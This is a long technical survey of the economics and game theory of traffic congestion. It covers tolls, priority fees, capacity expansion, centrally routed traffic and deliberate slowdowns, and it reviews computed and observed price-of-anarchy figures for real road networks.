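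An authority would usually rather collect money than pay it out. It can add charges without affecting drivers' choices if the charges come to the same total on every route between the same two places. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that tolls without subsidies are possible if the network has no cycles. With a single origin and destination, there are always tolls that satisfy a budget constraint, though they may include some subsidies.

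Marginal-cost tolls calculated at one demand generally differ from these, and they go out of date as demand changes. Paul and colleagues left such tolls in place on models of eight real road networks while demand rose to as much as three times its original level. They then added a fixed charge on roads that look like bottlenecks from the network's layout. This brought traffic on the bottlenecks 13% to 29% closer to its optimal level on four of the networks and made little or no difference there on the other four. The worst-case total cost changed by less than 0.25% on every network, so the main reason to add the charge is to protect particular roads rather than to save time overall.

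A fixed toll is also less suitable when people can decide not to travel. With p = 4 and a load of 0.3, another trip on the congestible road costs the traveller 0.008 and everyone else 0.032. A toll of 0.8 would deter anybody whose trip is worth less than 0.808, although most of those trips are worth making. The toll therefore has to equal the externality at the optimum for the current demand, not just produce the right difference between routes. Su, Mehr and Sastry prove in *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) that marginal-cost pricing still works if travellers value destinations differently and may stay at home. If a road has a hard capacity limit, drivers also have to pay for the scarce space. They assume that x·c(x) is convex and that a traveller's benefit is the value of the destination minus the cost of getting there.

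### Knight's private owner

The two-road game confirms Knight's claim that a private owner would charge the right toll. If the owner wants x drivers on the congestible road, the highest possible toll is 1 − x^p, since drivers can always take the constant road for 1. The revenue is therefore

x(1 − x^p).

This is the same expression as the total saving when x drivers stay, so an owner who maximises revenue also minimises total cost. The owner chooses x* and a toll of p/(p + 1), and keeps the entire saving k, so drivers are exactly as well off as on the untaxed roads.

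Knight's result depends on the alternative road. As McDonald explains, the constant road makes demand for the other one perfectly elastic, so that the owner can fill the road at a price just below the point where drivers leave, but can't sell a single trip above it. If the alternative is itself prone to congestion, that changes. Let the owner's road cost x and let the free road cost 1/2 + y/2 when it carries an amount y, with a total demand of 1:

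| | Toll | Traffic on the tolled road | Total cost | Time plus toll per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Best toll | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| Owner's toll | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.833 |

The owner charges twice the best toll, and the total cost is as high as if there were no toll. Each driver who leaves the tolled road slows down the free one, which increases what the remaining drivers will pay to avoid it. For a public authority, this slowdown is a reason to charge less. Its toll should equal the externality on the tolled road, here 0.5, minus the externality of the traffic it pushes onto the free road, here 0.25. In numerical examples that McDonald reports from his own earlier work, the best toll on one road beside a congested free road was about 25% to 45% of what it would be if both had tolls.

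Differences between drivers can also lead the owner to overcharge. In the earlier example with two equal groups and p = 4, the right toll is 0.4. An owner earns much more by charging 1.875, which only the half who care most about time will pay. The total cost is then 0.531, not far above the optimum of 0.465, but the owner takes everything those drivers would have gained.

### Optional priority fees

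Express lanes and priority queues charge only those who choose to pay. Li, Skopalik and Uetz (2026), in *Selfish routing games with priority lanes*, examine whether such voluntary payments can replace a compulsory toll. In their model, drivers on every road can pay a fee to go ahead of those who don't. The travel cost of a road is an average over the order in which drivers pass, so priority changes who waits but not the total delay. They prove that if each road's cost is linear and its fee equals the externality at the optimal flow, the equilibrium flow is optimal.

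On the two roads with p = 1, the fee is 1/2, and all drivers on the congestible road end up paying it. Half the traffic uses that road, so each driver there has an average travel cost of 1/2, or a total cost of 1 with the fee. A driver who refused to pay would wait behind all the others and have a travel cost of 1, so paying and refusing are equally good. Although the fee is nominally voluntary, it raises the same revenue as the toll. The calculation also works for higher exponents on these two roads, with a fee of p/(p + 1). Li and colleagues leave larger networks with nonlinear costs as an open question and expect new effects there.

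They also show that a single fee for all roads can fail badly. In their example, a constant-cost route runs beside routes made of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more short roads in a row. These routes all cost the same at the same load, but drivers on longer ones meet the fee more often. Any uniform fee is therefore too small to matter on most of the short routes or too high for anyone to buy priority on most of the long ones. As the number of routes grows, the ratio to the optimum approaches 4/3 even with the best uniform fee, so the fee achieves almost nothing. Li and colleagues also note that an optional fee, unlike a toll, can't close a road. It could not reproduce the toll that empties the extra road in Braess's network at no cost to anyone, because drivers could still use the regular service for free.

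### Traffic that varies over time

In all of these models, traffic is a steady flow. On a real road, traffic builds up and disperses, so a driver who leaves ten minutes later may meet a different queue. In *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows*, Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2026) let the toll on each road change over time, but require it to be the same for all drivers at any given moment. They ask which traffic patterns such tolls can produce when drivers value time differently.

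If all drivers have the same destination, suitable tolls exist for almost any traffic pattern. The theorem covers every pattern that lasts a limited time and in which no traffic leaves the destination again. It assumes that every road takes some time even when empty, and that drivers minimise a weighted sum of time and tolls. It applies to the pattern with the lowest total travel time if that pattern meets these conditions, but it doesn't identify the pattern, which is a separate and difficult problem.

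When drivers have several destinations, tolls can't produce some traffic patterns. Suppose two groups of drivers could lower their combined private costs by exchanging parts of their routes, without changing the traffic on any road at any moment. The exchange wouldn't change the total they pay in tolls, so at least one group would want to change routes whatever the tolls were. Graf and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, tolls can produce a pattern exactly when no reassignment of this general kind would lower the drivers' combined private costs, with travel times held at their values in that pattern.

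A single constant toll guarantees the optimal flow in the static game, but constant tolls are less dependable when queues can form. According to Graf and colleagues, recent work by Rosner, Schröder and Vargas Koch shows that with constant tolls and a steady inflow of traffic, different equilibria can have different costs, and traffic may not reach a steady state in finite time.

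## Remedies other than taxes

An authority that cannot charge drivers can still add capacity, route some travellers itself, or deliberately slow a road. In the two-road network with a demand of 1, each remedy can reduce the total cost to the original optimum, as the right toll does. The remedies differ in how well they work at other levels of demand and in who bears the burden.

### Selfish traffic against twice as much optimal traffic

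There is a short proof of Roughgarden and Tardos's theorem that the total cost of selfish routing is at most that of an optimal flow with twice the traffic.

Let f be the equilibrium flow and g any flow with twice the traffic between each origin and destination. Suppose each road's cost cannot fall below its equilibrium value c(f), even if g puts less traffic there. Every route then costs at least as much as the cheapest route between the same places did at equilibrium. Twice as many travellers each bear at least that cost, so their total cost is at least 2C(f), where C(f) is the total cost at equilibrium.

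The floors account for at most C(f) of this total. They change nothing on roads where g is at least f. On any other road they add g·(c(f) − c(g)), which is at most f·c(f). Removing all the floors therefore leaves

C(g) ≥ 2C(f) − C(f) = C(f).

With 1 + γ times the traffic instead of twice as much, the same steps give C(g) ≥ γ·C(f). No better bound holds for all cost functions, because the two roads have an equilibrium cost of 1 at a demand of 1, and their optimal cost at a demand of 1 + γ is 1 + γ − k, which approaches γ as p grows.

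For polynomial costs, less extra traffic is enough. The floor on a road adds at most k·f·c(f), because k is the largest share of a road's equilibrium cost that rerouting can save. Selfish routing therefore costs no more than an optimal flow with 1 + k times the traffic, which means 25% more traffic for linear costs and 53% more for degree 4. But Roughgarden and Tardos show that no comparable theorem holds for a finite number of players who must each send all their traffic along one route.

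Roughgarden restates the theorem in terms of faster roads. Suppose every road's cost changes from c(x) to c(x/2)/2. If f is an equilibrium on the new roads, then f/2 is an equilibrium on the old roads at half the demand. Both have the same total cost, since f·c(f/2)/2 equals (f/2)·c(f/2). By the theorem, this cost is at most the optimal cost of routing the full demand on the old roads.

For a communication link with queueing delay 1/(u − x), the new cost is 1/(2u − x), so selfish routing with every link's capacity doubled does at least as well as optimal routing with the original capacities. For roads, the requirement is harder to meet, because the new cost function also halves the travel time on an empty road. This change can also be far larger than necessary. On the two roads with p = 4 and a demand of 1, it lowers the total cost to 1/32, or about 0.031, while the original optimum is 0.465.

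### Widening the congestible road

Suppose the authority widens only the congestible road. With capacity u, a trip on it costs (x/u)^p, and u = 1 gives the original road. At a demand of 1, everyone still takes the widened road, at a cost of u^(−p) each. This cost equals the original optimal cost when u is the p-th root of the price of anarchy. Matching the optimum therefore requires 33% more capacity for p = 1, 21% more for p = 4 and only 3% more for p = 100.

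Selfish routing is still inefficient after the road is widened. With p = 100 and 3% more capacity, it gives a total cost of 0.055, which a planner could halve to 0.027 by moving 1.7% of the travellers to the constant road.

If demand exceeds the new capacity, however, widening the road does not reduce anyone's cost, because travellers move over from the constant road until the congestible road again costs 1. With p = 100 and a demand of 1.1, adding 10% to the capacity leaves the total cost at 1.1. Adding a further 2.2 percentage points reduces it to 0.155, the optimum for the original roads.

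Economists call this the Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox, and experimenters have tested it in the laboratory. McDonald recounts that Downs proposed a "law of peak-hour expressway congestion" in 1962, arguing that a wider expressway attracts travelers from other roads, times of day and modes of travel. The rush hour becomes shorter, but its worst congestion remains. McDonald adds that the new capacity also attracts people who previously did not travel and leads others to move house or change jobs, which creates more traffic. He reports growing evidence that this latent demand is substantial.

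The paradox holds fully only if the alternative road never gets congested. In the earlier example, with costs of x on the main road and 1/2 + y/2 on the alternative, widening the main road by 20% reduces everyone's cost from 0.667 to 0.625, because drivers who move to it reduce congestion on the alternative.

With the right toll, new capacity lowers the total cost even when the alternative is uncongested. On the original pair of roads, the total cost is then r − uk whenever demand exceeds the optimal load, so each unit of capacity lowers it by k. At a demand of 1.1 and p = 100, 5% more capacity reduces the total cost by 0.047 with the toll and not at all without it.

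### Routing some travellers centrally

A planner may control part of the traffic and let everyone else choose their routes selfishly. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and the others respond. In *Selfish Routing* (2002), Roughgarden gives the example of a communication network that charges less to customers who let the operator choose their routes. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) applies the idea to roads that autonomous cars share with human drivers.

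On the two roads with a demand of 1, the planner should send controlled travellers to the constant road, up to the optimal number. The selfish travellers all stay on the congestible road, which costs less than 1. For p = 100, controlling 4.5% of the traffic is enough to achieve the optimum, and smaller shares already help a great deal:

| Share controlled (p = 100) | Total cost | Ratio to the optimum | Guaranteed ratio on parallel roads |
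|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.905 | 16.6 | 1000 |
| 0.5% | 0.608 | 11.1 | 200 |
| 1% | 0.372 | 6.8 | 100 |
| 2% | 0.150 | 2.7 | 50 |
| 3% | 0.076 | 1.4 | 33 |
| 4.5% | 0.055 | 1 | 22 |

The last column gives a bound that Roughgarden proves for any number of parallel roads whose costs are continuous and never fall as traffic grows. A planner who controls a share q of the traffic can keep the total cost to at most 1/q times the optimum.

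The benefit depends on how the planner routes this share. A planner who minimises only the controlled travellers' cost may put them all on the congestible road and gain nothing. The planner could instead split the controlled travellers between the roads in the optimal proportions. With half the traffic under control and p = 100, this moves only half as many people off the congestible road as the optimum requires and leaves the total cost at 0.122.

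Roughgarden's strategy, Largest Latency First, starts from the optimal flow for all the traffic. The planner fills the slowest road in that flow to its optimal load, then the next slowest, and so on until the controlled traffic runs out. Selfish travellers will crowd onto the fast roads anyway, so the planner's traffic is more useful on the roads they avoid.

Roughgarden proves the guarantee by induction on the number of roads, but a direct argument also works. Let the total traffic be 1, and let L be the cost of a selfish traveller's trip. Every road costs at least L, since otherwise selfish travellers would switch to it. The controlled travellers' combined cost D is therefore at least qL.

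Their roads also cost at least L in the optimal flow. If one of them cost less, so would every road that is faster in that flow. All of these roads would now have to carry more than their optimal traffic to cost L. But the planner has already filled the slower roads, so there isn't enough traffic for that.

The controlled travellers' roads therefore cost no more now than in the optimal flow. A road that they share with selfish travellers costs exactly L, and any other carries at most its optimal load. The optimal total cost is then at least D, while the actual total is

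D + (1 − q)L ≤ D + (1 − q)D/q = D/q.

No strategy can guarantee a better ratio. Suppose that the congestible road has a capacity of 1 − q. The selfish travellers alone can fill it, so everyone has a cost of 1 whatever the planner does. The optimal cost is 1 − (1 − q)k, which approaches q as p grows.

The same thing happens on the original roads when demand is high. With p = 100 and a demand of 1.1, a planner who controls 9% of the traffic achieves nothing, because the remaining travellers are enough to fill the congestible road. The planner needs 13% to reach the optimum. Kaporis, Politopoulou and Spirakis (2005), in *The price of Optimum in Stackelberg games*, call this minimum share the "price of optimum" and give a simple algorithm for computing it on parallel links. On the two roads it is 1 − x*/r for any demand r above x*, so it approaches 100% as r grows.

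With linear costs on parallel roads, Roughgarden improves the guarantee to 4/(3 + q), which falls from 4/3 with no control to 1 with full control. Finding the planner's best strategy is NP-hard even in this case, so there is probably no fast algorithm for it. The 1/q guarantee fails in general networks, including the four-node network of Braess's paradox.

### Slowing a road on purpose

Making a road slower can reduce the total cost if it changes route choices enough. In *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012) let a designer raise the cost function of any road before an adversary picks the demand. They divide the equilibrium cost on the slowed roads by the optimal cost on the original ones, so the equilibrium cost includes any added delay that travellers suffer.

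On parallel roads, adding a delay that increases continuously with traffic cannot lower anyone's cost. If the delay changes the split, some road carries more traffic than before, and its cost is at least the original equilibrium cost. When costs are continuous, no traveller can be on a cheaper road, because others would switch to it. A delay can therefore help only if it starts with a jump.

On the two roads, the designer can leave the congestible road's cost at x^p up to the optimal load x* and raise it above 1 for any heavier load. Once the load reaches x*, the next traveller would trigger the jump and so prefers the constant-cost road. The flow is then optimal at every demand, and nobody experiences the extra delay.

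Capping traffic is harder when both roads get congested, because the optimal load on each keeps rising with demand. With the earlier roads that cost x and 1/2 + y/2, the optimal flow starts using the second road when the first carries 1/4. If the designer caps the first road at that load, the total cost at a demand of 1/2 falls from 0.250 to 0.219, close to the optimum of 0.208. At a demand of 1, however, the total cost rises from 0.667 to 0.719, because the cap forces too much traffic onto the second road.

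Christodoulou and colleagues therefore intervene only when the second road is much less sensitive to congestion than the first. Suppose the first road's cost rises R times as fast per unit of traffic as the second's. Without intervention, the ratio is at most 4(R + 1)/(3R + 4) at any demand, and this bound approaches 4/3 as R grows. With the limit, the ratio is at most 1 + 1/R. Both bounds equal 5/4 at R = 4, so a designer who imposes the limit only for larger R guarantees a ratio of at most 5/4 for any two roads with linear costs.

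The designer does better by raising the first road's cost to a finite level, and only over a certain range of loads, so that the road can take more traffic again when demand is very high. This reduces the worst ratio to between 1.191 and 1.192. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that this is the best possible for fixed rules under which each road's cost depends only on its own traffic and never falls as traffic grows. They also bring the ratio strictly below 4/3 for any given number of parallel roads with linear costs, but leave more general networks as a major open problem.

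Two suggested remedies are a lower speed limit when traffic passes a threshold and a cap on how many vehicles may enter per minute. On the two roads, the cap loses its whole benefit if drivers can wait at the entrance. They will join the queue until waiting and driving together cost 1, the same as the constant road, so everyone's cost returns to 1. A toll also raises the cost of the congestible road to 1, but the authority can return the toll money to travellers.

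### What each remedy must know, and who pays

The remedies differ most when demand is not what the authority expected. The following table sets each of them for a demand of 1 with p = 100 and then lets demand rise:

| Total cost, excluding tolls | Demand 1 | Demand 1.02 | Demand 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| 3% more capacity | 0.055 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Central routing of 4.5% of the traffic | 0.055 | 0.12 | 1.10 |
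| Fixed toll | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.155 |
| Jump in cost at x*, without queues | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.155 |

Anyone building new capacity has to know the highest demand it will face, and a planner who routes travellers centrally has to know the current demand to divert the right number. The toll and the jump work at every demand here, but setting either one requires knowing the exponent. The toll also depends on the cost of the constant road, and the jump on the capacity of the congestible one. An error in the jump does less harm than an error in the toll. Placing the jump 1% too high raises the total cost at a demand of 1 by 12%, whereas a toll 1% too high empties the congestible road.

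New capacity benefits all travellers equally when it works, but somebody has to pay for the construction. Central routing and the jump cost little to build, but at a demand of 1 they benefit only those who stay on the congestible road. Unlike a toll, neither raises money to compensate travellers on the other road.

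## How inefficient real road networks are computed to be

How much a toll or other remedy could save on real roads depends on how far selfish traffic is from the optimum. Researchers can't measure this gap directly, because sensors record current travel times and the optimal flow has never occurred. They have to calculate the optimal flow from a formula that relates each road's travel time to its traffic.

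### The Bureau of Public Roads formula

The usual choice is the formula of the US Bureau of Public Roads, a predecessor of today's Federal Highway Administration. It puts the travel time on a road at

T · (1 + 0.15 · (x/m)^4),

where T is the free-flow time, x the traffic and m the road's capacity. A trip takes 15% longer at capacity than on the empty road, and 3.4 times as long at twice the capacity. The formula permits such loads because m is not a hard limit.

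With an exponent of 4, the price of anarchy can be at most 2.15. For a real city this is a ceiling and not a forecast, since two roads reach it only if the free-flow time is negligible compared with the delay. A small change to Roughgarden's proof gives a limit that takes the free-flow time into account. When traffic on a road falls from f to g, the free-flow part of each remaining trip stays the same. Only the delay can shrink, and rerouting saves at most a share k of it:

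g·(c(f) − c(g)) ≤ k·f·(c(f) − c(0)).

Adding this up over all roads and using the equilibrium inequality gives

C(f) − C(g) ≤ k·D(f),

where D(f) is the total delay at equilibrium, compared with driving the same routes on empty roads. For an exponent of 4, k is 0.535. Selfish route choice therefore accounts for at most 53.5% of the time lost to congestion, whatever the network looks like.

If delay makes up a share δ of total travel time, the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − 0.535δ). This bound is 1.15 where traffic makes trips take a third longer and 1.37 where it doubles travel time. For Los Angeles, where Correa and colleagues cite trips that take 1.75 times as long as on uncongested roads, it is 1.30. Their own bound required every road to satisfy the limit on congestion, but for costs of this form it is enough for the citywide average to satisfy it.

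The exponent is uncertain. Some researchers use 10, while the economist Gabriel Kreindler measured a roughly linear relation between traffic and delay in Bangalore, which means an exponent of about 1. Selfish routing can cause at most 25% of the delay with an exponent of 1 and at most 72% with an exponent of 10.

### Computations with an assumed formula

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, computed the equilibrium and optimal flows for the main streets of Boston, London and New York. Their map of Boston has 246 road segments and 88 intersections, with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour everywhere and a capacity of about 2,000 vehicles per hour for each lane. All the traffic runs from Harvard Square to Boston Common. As they increased the traffic, the price of anarchy rose to a peak of 1.30 at 10,000 vehicles per hour. The peaks were 1.24 in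 London and 1.28 in New York, each for traffic between one pair of places. At the Boston peak, drivers waste 23% of the time they actually spend travelling. Youn and colleagues describe this as wasting 30% of their travel time, but they measure the waste relative to the optimal time.

These figures are probably somewhat high. Youn and colleagues used an exponent of 10 and a coefficient of 0.2, citing a fit to traffic data, and they report the ratio at the traffic volume where it is largest. Their model also has a single origin and destination, so it leaves out everyone else who uses these streets. The worst-case ratio for an exponent of 10 is 3.51, far above even the Boston peak.

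They also looked for Braess's paradox by closing one street at a time. In Boston, closing any one of six streets would shorten the average trip at equilibrium. They found seven such streets in London and twelve in New York, but note that different start and end points can change which streets these are.

Later computations with realistic travel patterns give smaller ratios. In *The Loss of Efficiency Caused by Agents’ Uncoordinated Routing in Transport Networks*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2014) used census data on where people in the San Francisco Bay Area live and work to assign their morning trips to the roads of three counties. They used the Bureau of Public Roads formula with its common parameter values. When they scaled all trips up and down together, the ratio never exceeded 1.041 in San Francisco, 1.043 in Santa Clara and 1.033 in Alameda. In San Francisco the ratio peaked at the estimated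 actual level of traffic, and was 1.021 at half that level and 1.01 at twice that level.

In San Francisco, a ratio of 1.041 still amounts to about 1,070 avoidable hours of driving in a single morning hour. A planner would avoid them mostly by moving traffic from a few highways to nearby arterial roads, much as in Pigou's two-road example. Only about 5% of the city's road segments need a large change. The largest reductions would be on moderately overloaded roads, not the fullest ones.

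Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, estimated travel demand from mobile phone records in five urban areas. They inferred where people live and work, and computed average commuting times in the morning peak:

| Urban area | Free-flow time (minutes) | Equilibrium (minutes) | Optimum (minutes) | Price of anarchy | Share of delay due to selfish routing | Ceiling on the price of anarchy for exponent 4 |
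|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 20.6 | 34.7 | 32.1 | 1.08 | 18% | 1.28 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 21.1 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 1.08 | 21% | 1.25 |
| Boston | 19.3 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 1.05 | 16% | 1.19 |
| Lisbon | 22.4 | 30.4 | 28.3 | 1.07 | 27% | 1.16 |
| Porto | 15.3 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 1.06 | 28% | 1.12 |

The last column applies the formula 1/(1 − 0.535δ) to the delay in each city. Congestion in these cities is too mild to produce a price of anarchy near 2.15, even with the worst possible street networks. Selfish routing causes between a sixth and just over a quarter of the delay, compared with a maximum of 53.5%. Perfect coordination would save the average commuter one to three minutes. Çolak and colleagues point out that this is less than the ordinary variation in travel times.

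Çolak and colleagues also checked their equilibrium times against an online map service, using the 2,000 busiest pairs of places in each city. The computed times were longer overall than the service's. They take this as evidence that real route choices lie between equilibrium and optimum, but errors in the estimated demand or in the travel-time formula would explain it just as well.

### Estimates from observed traffic

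Two groups tried to rely less on assumptions. In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) inferred the travel-time formula from data on eastern Massachusetts. They had average speeds for every minute of 2012 on more than 13,000 road segments, and used a traffic model to convert the speeds into flows. They assumed that these flows were an equilibrium and searched for the polynomial travel-time formula under which the flows came closest to being one. They then estimated the number of trips between each pair of places, computed the optimal flow for those trips, and compared its total travel time with that of the observed flows.

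For the evening peak in April 2012, the average ratio was about 1.5 on each of three highway networks. The daily values on the middle-sized network ranged from close to 1 to above 2.2. They showed no obvious correlation with the values on the largest network, even though the largest network contains the middle-sized one.

These estimates are much higher than the others, and one of the paper's own results gives reason to doubt them. Zhang and colleagues found almost no congestion on any road of the largest network on Sunday 15 April, yet switching to the optimal flow reduced the computed cost fairly consistently across its zones. If drivers are at equilibrium, rerouting can save at most part of the delay, so it should have saved very little that day. Some of the measured gap must have another source. The observed flows may not have been an equilibrium, or the estimated trips may not have matched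 those flows, in which case the ratio compares different amounts of travel.

The other group, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), used individual trips in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* They took the same kind of sensor data from Singapore students that Benita and colleagues later used to study free-flow times, and divided the recorded duration of the students' morning trips by the duration that Google Directions gave for the best route. The ratio was 1.11 with Google's times for heavy traffic and 1.22 with those for light traffic, which they treat as lower and upper bounds on the price of anarchy.

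The upper bound is reasonable, since even the optimal flow is no faster than light traffic. The lower bound is unreliable because it uses Google's best route in heavy traffic, which is the best for one driver given what everyone else is doing. The resulting ratio mainly measures how far drivers are from their own quickest route. On the two roads with p = 1, everyone at equilibrium is already on such a route, so this method would give a ratio of 1 when the price of anarchy is 4/3. At the optimal split, the average trip takes 3/4 and the quickest available one takes 1/2, so it would give 1.5 even though no planner could reduce the average.

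The overall figures also include students who took public transport, for whom the ratio was about 1. For students who travelled by car, the ratio was 1.40 using heavy-traffic times and 1.94 using light-traffic times. The car data therefore rule out little of the range below 2.15.

*Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), a later version of the paper, now calls its ratio the "stress of catastrophe" rather than a price of anarchy. It covers 15,875 students and compares each trip's duration with the time it would take if the traveller were alone on the network. The resulting ratio is 1.34. This is an upper bound on the price of anarchy because it counts all congestion as waste, including the part that no rerouting could remove.

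The data are more useful for testing whether traffic is close to an equilibrium. Among students who used the same means of transport every day, about 94% also kept to the same route. But students were often slower than a neighbour who went to the same school by the same means at about the same time. The median difference, excluding the fastest student in each group, was 4 minutes and 40 seconds, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes. A stable choice of route is therefore not necessarily the quickest, although Wardrop's condition requires it to be. Some of the difference may come from where in the neighbourhood the students live.

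### Why the ratio returns to 1

O'Hare, Connors and Watling (2016) found that the price of anarchy follows the same pattern in three cities as demand grows. It is 1 at first, then fluctuates, and finally decays in a similar way in each city, according to the passage quoted by Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues in their paper on highly congested networks.

Both ends of this curve follow from the form of the costs. Let A be the total free-flow time of a flow and D its total delay. If the delay on every road rises with the same power p of its traffic, then

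total cost = A + D, and potential = A + D/(p + 1).

In light traffic D is negligible, so the potential is nearly equal to the total cost, and the equilibrium, which minimises the potential, nearly minimises the total cost too. In heavy traffic A is negligible, so the potential is nearly the total cost divided by p + 1, and the equilibrium again nearly minimises the total cost.

Two inequalities make this exact. The waste is at most k·D(f), which is a vanishing share of the total cost in light traffic. It is also at most p·A(g), where g is the optimal flow. To see this, note that the equilibrium potential is no higher than the optimal flow's, and multiply both by p + 1:

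(p + 1)·A(f) + D(f) ≤ (p + 1)·A(g) + D(g).

Subtracting p·A(f) from both sides leaves the equilibrium cost on the left and at most C(g) + p·A(g) on the right. Total free-flow time grows in proportion to the number of trips, while total delay grows with that number raised to the power p + 1, so A(g)'s share of the total cost approaches zero as traffic grows. The price of anarchy can be well above 1 only when free-flow time and delay both contribute substantially to the total cost.

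Youn and colleagues used a similar argument to predict where the ratio peaks. For random networks of 100 nodes with linear costs, they estimated that the peak should come roughly where the constant and rising parts of a typical road's cost are equal, at a volume somewhat above 25. The computed peaks fell between 30 and 60 for all four types of network they tried.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that the ratio tends to 1 at both extremes for any polynomial costs, even if the exponents differ between roads. The network can have any layout and any number of origins and destinations, as long as each origin-destination pair keeps a fixed share of the traffic. Their proof compares every road's cost with a single benchmark function. In the limit, the trips with the highest costs dominate the total cost, and the roads that matter for them have costs that approach fixed multiples of the benchmark.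 The network then resembles one where every road costs ax^p with the same p, for which selfish routing is optimal.

The road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, a standard test case with 528 pairs of origins and destinations, illustrates this. The ratio is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips per hour. It later peaks, then falls to 1.005 at the observed level of about 360,000. Both flows could use only the five shortest routes for each pair, which may lower the ratio.

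The result does not hold for all cost functions. In a two-road example from the earlier paper by Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, one road costs x at load x, and the other's cost rises in steps. It is 2 for loads above 1 and up to 2, 4 for loads up to 4, 8 for loads up to 8, and so on, with the same pattern continuing downwards for loads below 1. At a demand just above 3, both roads cost 2 at equilibrium, for a total of 6. A planner would put only 1 on the first road and 2 on the second, for a total of 5, so the ratio is 6/5. Doubling the demand doubles every cost, so the ratio is 6/5 again just above 6, 12, 24 and so on, although it falls back to 1 in between.

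Smooth costs can behave the same way. The later paper gives an example with three parallel roads, two of which have cost x^p multiplied by a factor that oscillates gently as traffic grows. The ratio keeps oscillating between two values above 1, so it does not tend to 1 in light or heavy traffic.

The price of anarchy can be close to 1 even when heavy traffic is moving badly. In Pigou's two-road network with very high demand, nearly all drivers take the road with constant travel time in both the equilibrium and the optimal flow, because the other road can carry only a small share of them before it becomes just as slow. Monnot and colleagues liken this to a city with so many cars that one might as well walk. They compared travel times with those on empty roads because the price of anarchy is close to 1 both in such a city and in one without congestion.

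### Where the kinks come from

Between the two extremes, the computed curves have sharp corners. Braess's network, with its two original routes and the middle route over the free road, shows how these arise. As demand r grows, the routes in use change twice:

| Demand r | Routes in use at equilibrium | Cost of a trip | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/2 | Middle route | 2r | 1 |
| 1/2 to 1 | Middle route | 2r | 4r²/(4r − 1) |
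| 1 to 2 | All three | 2 | 4/(r + 2) |
| Above 2 | The two original routes | 1 + r/2 | 1 |

At r = 1, drivers start using the original routes and the cost of a trip stops rising. The ratio peaks at 4/3 and turns sharply downwards. At r = 2, drivers stop using the middle route and trips start to get slower again. The ratio reaches 1 and stops falling. The planner's routes also change, at r = 1/2 and r = 1, but these changes cause no corners in the ratio's curve. This is because the planner starts using a route when its marginal cost equals that of the others, so the slope of the optimal cost does not jump.

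Cominetti and colleagues study the ratio as a function of demand. They prove that with linear costs and one origin and destination, the set of minimum-cost routes changes only finitely many times as demand grows, though the number of changes can be exponential in the size of the network. Between changes, the ratio either moves in one direction or falls and then rises, so it peaks only at a change. With other costs, the set can change infinitely many times.

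O'Hare and colleagues had already linked the fluctuations to routes coming into and dropping out of use, and had made a conjecture about these transitions. According to Wang and colleagues, *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games* (2023) settled that conjecture for networks with many origins and destinations when all demands grow in proportion. The conjectured pattern can fail if demands grow at different rates.

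Wang and colleagues let each demand vary separately. In one of their examples, the roads from A to B and from B to C each cost x, the number of people using the road, and a direct road from A to C costs x + 90. Travellers from A to C can drive through B or directly, and the others have no choice. With 15 people travelling from A to C and 30 from B to C, the price of anarchy rises from 1.14 to 1.20 as the number travelling from A to B goes from 20 to 30, then falls to 1.16 at 40. The peak is a kink, caused by the additional travellers from A to B even though their own route never changes. When there are 30 of them, each road through B costs 45, so the direct road becomes just as good for travellers from A to C.

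The same thing happens on the Sioux Falls network. Using the Bureau of Public Roads formula, Wang and colleagues increased the demand between one pair of places and kept the other 527 demands fixed. At one of two neighbouring kinks they examined, drivers between another pair stop using one of their three routes. At the next kink, drivers between a third pair start using an additional route. Drivers between the pair with increasing demand use the same direct road throughout. If the formula is linear instead and all demands grow together, the equilibrium routes change at 247 levels of demand.

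Because the curve has so many kinks, the ratio at one level of demand can be a poor guide to the ratio at another. On real networks the effect seems small, since the ratio stays below 1.05 across the whole curve in the three Bay Area counties.

### What static formulas leave out

All these computations assign a fixed number of trips to a typical hour and give each road one travel time for that hour, which describes bottlenecks poorly. Suppose a road can let through 2,000 cars per hour, and 3,000 arrive during one hour. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, all of them get through, and each trip takes 76% longer than on an empty road. If the trip takes five minutes when the road is empty, the delay is just under four minutes. In reality, 1,000 cars are still waiting at the end of the hour. The last driver to arrive waits half an hour, the average wait is 15 minutes, and the queue also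 delays people who arrive in the next hour.

A queue of 1,000 cars is about seven kilometres long in a single lane, so it can block junctions upstream and delay drivers who turn off before the bottleneck. This is called spillback. The static formula assigns the delay only to drivers who use the overloaded road, so its estimates of how large the externality is and who bears it can be wrong.

The data from eastern Massachusetts show some sign of this problem. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate cost function for each part of the day and found that travel times were more sensitive to traffic in the rush hours than at other times. If the traffic on a road determined its travel time, as the formula assumes, one function should fit the whole day.

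Static models also hold departure times fixed. If the 3,000 drivers in the example spread their arrivals over an hour and a half, no queue would form, and nobody would have to change route. A computed ratio of 1.05 means that better route choices alone would save about 5% of travel time if people made the same trips at the same times. It excludes any savings from changing departure times.

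## Experiments on route choice and evidence from road tolls

Most calculations of the price of anarchy in real cities assume that drivers are at equilibrium. A laboratory experiment can test this assumption because the experimenter sets the travel times and can calculate the equilibrium exactly. Field experiments and existing road tolls provide less controlled evidence, but they involve commuters who have to arrive on time.

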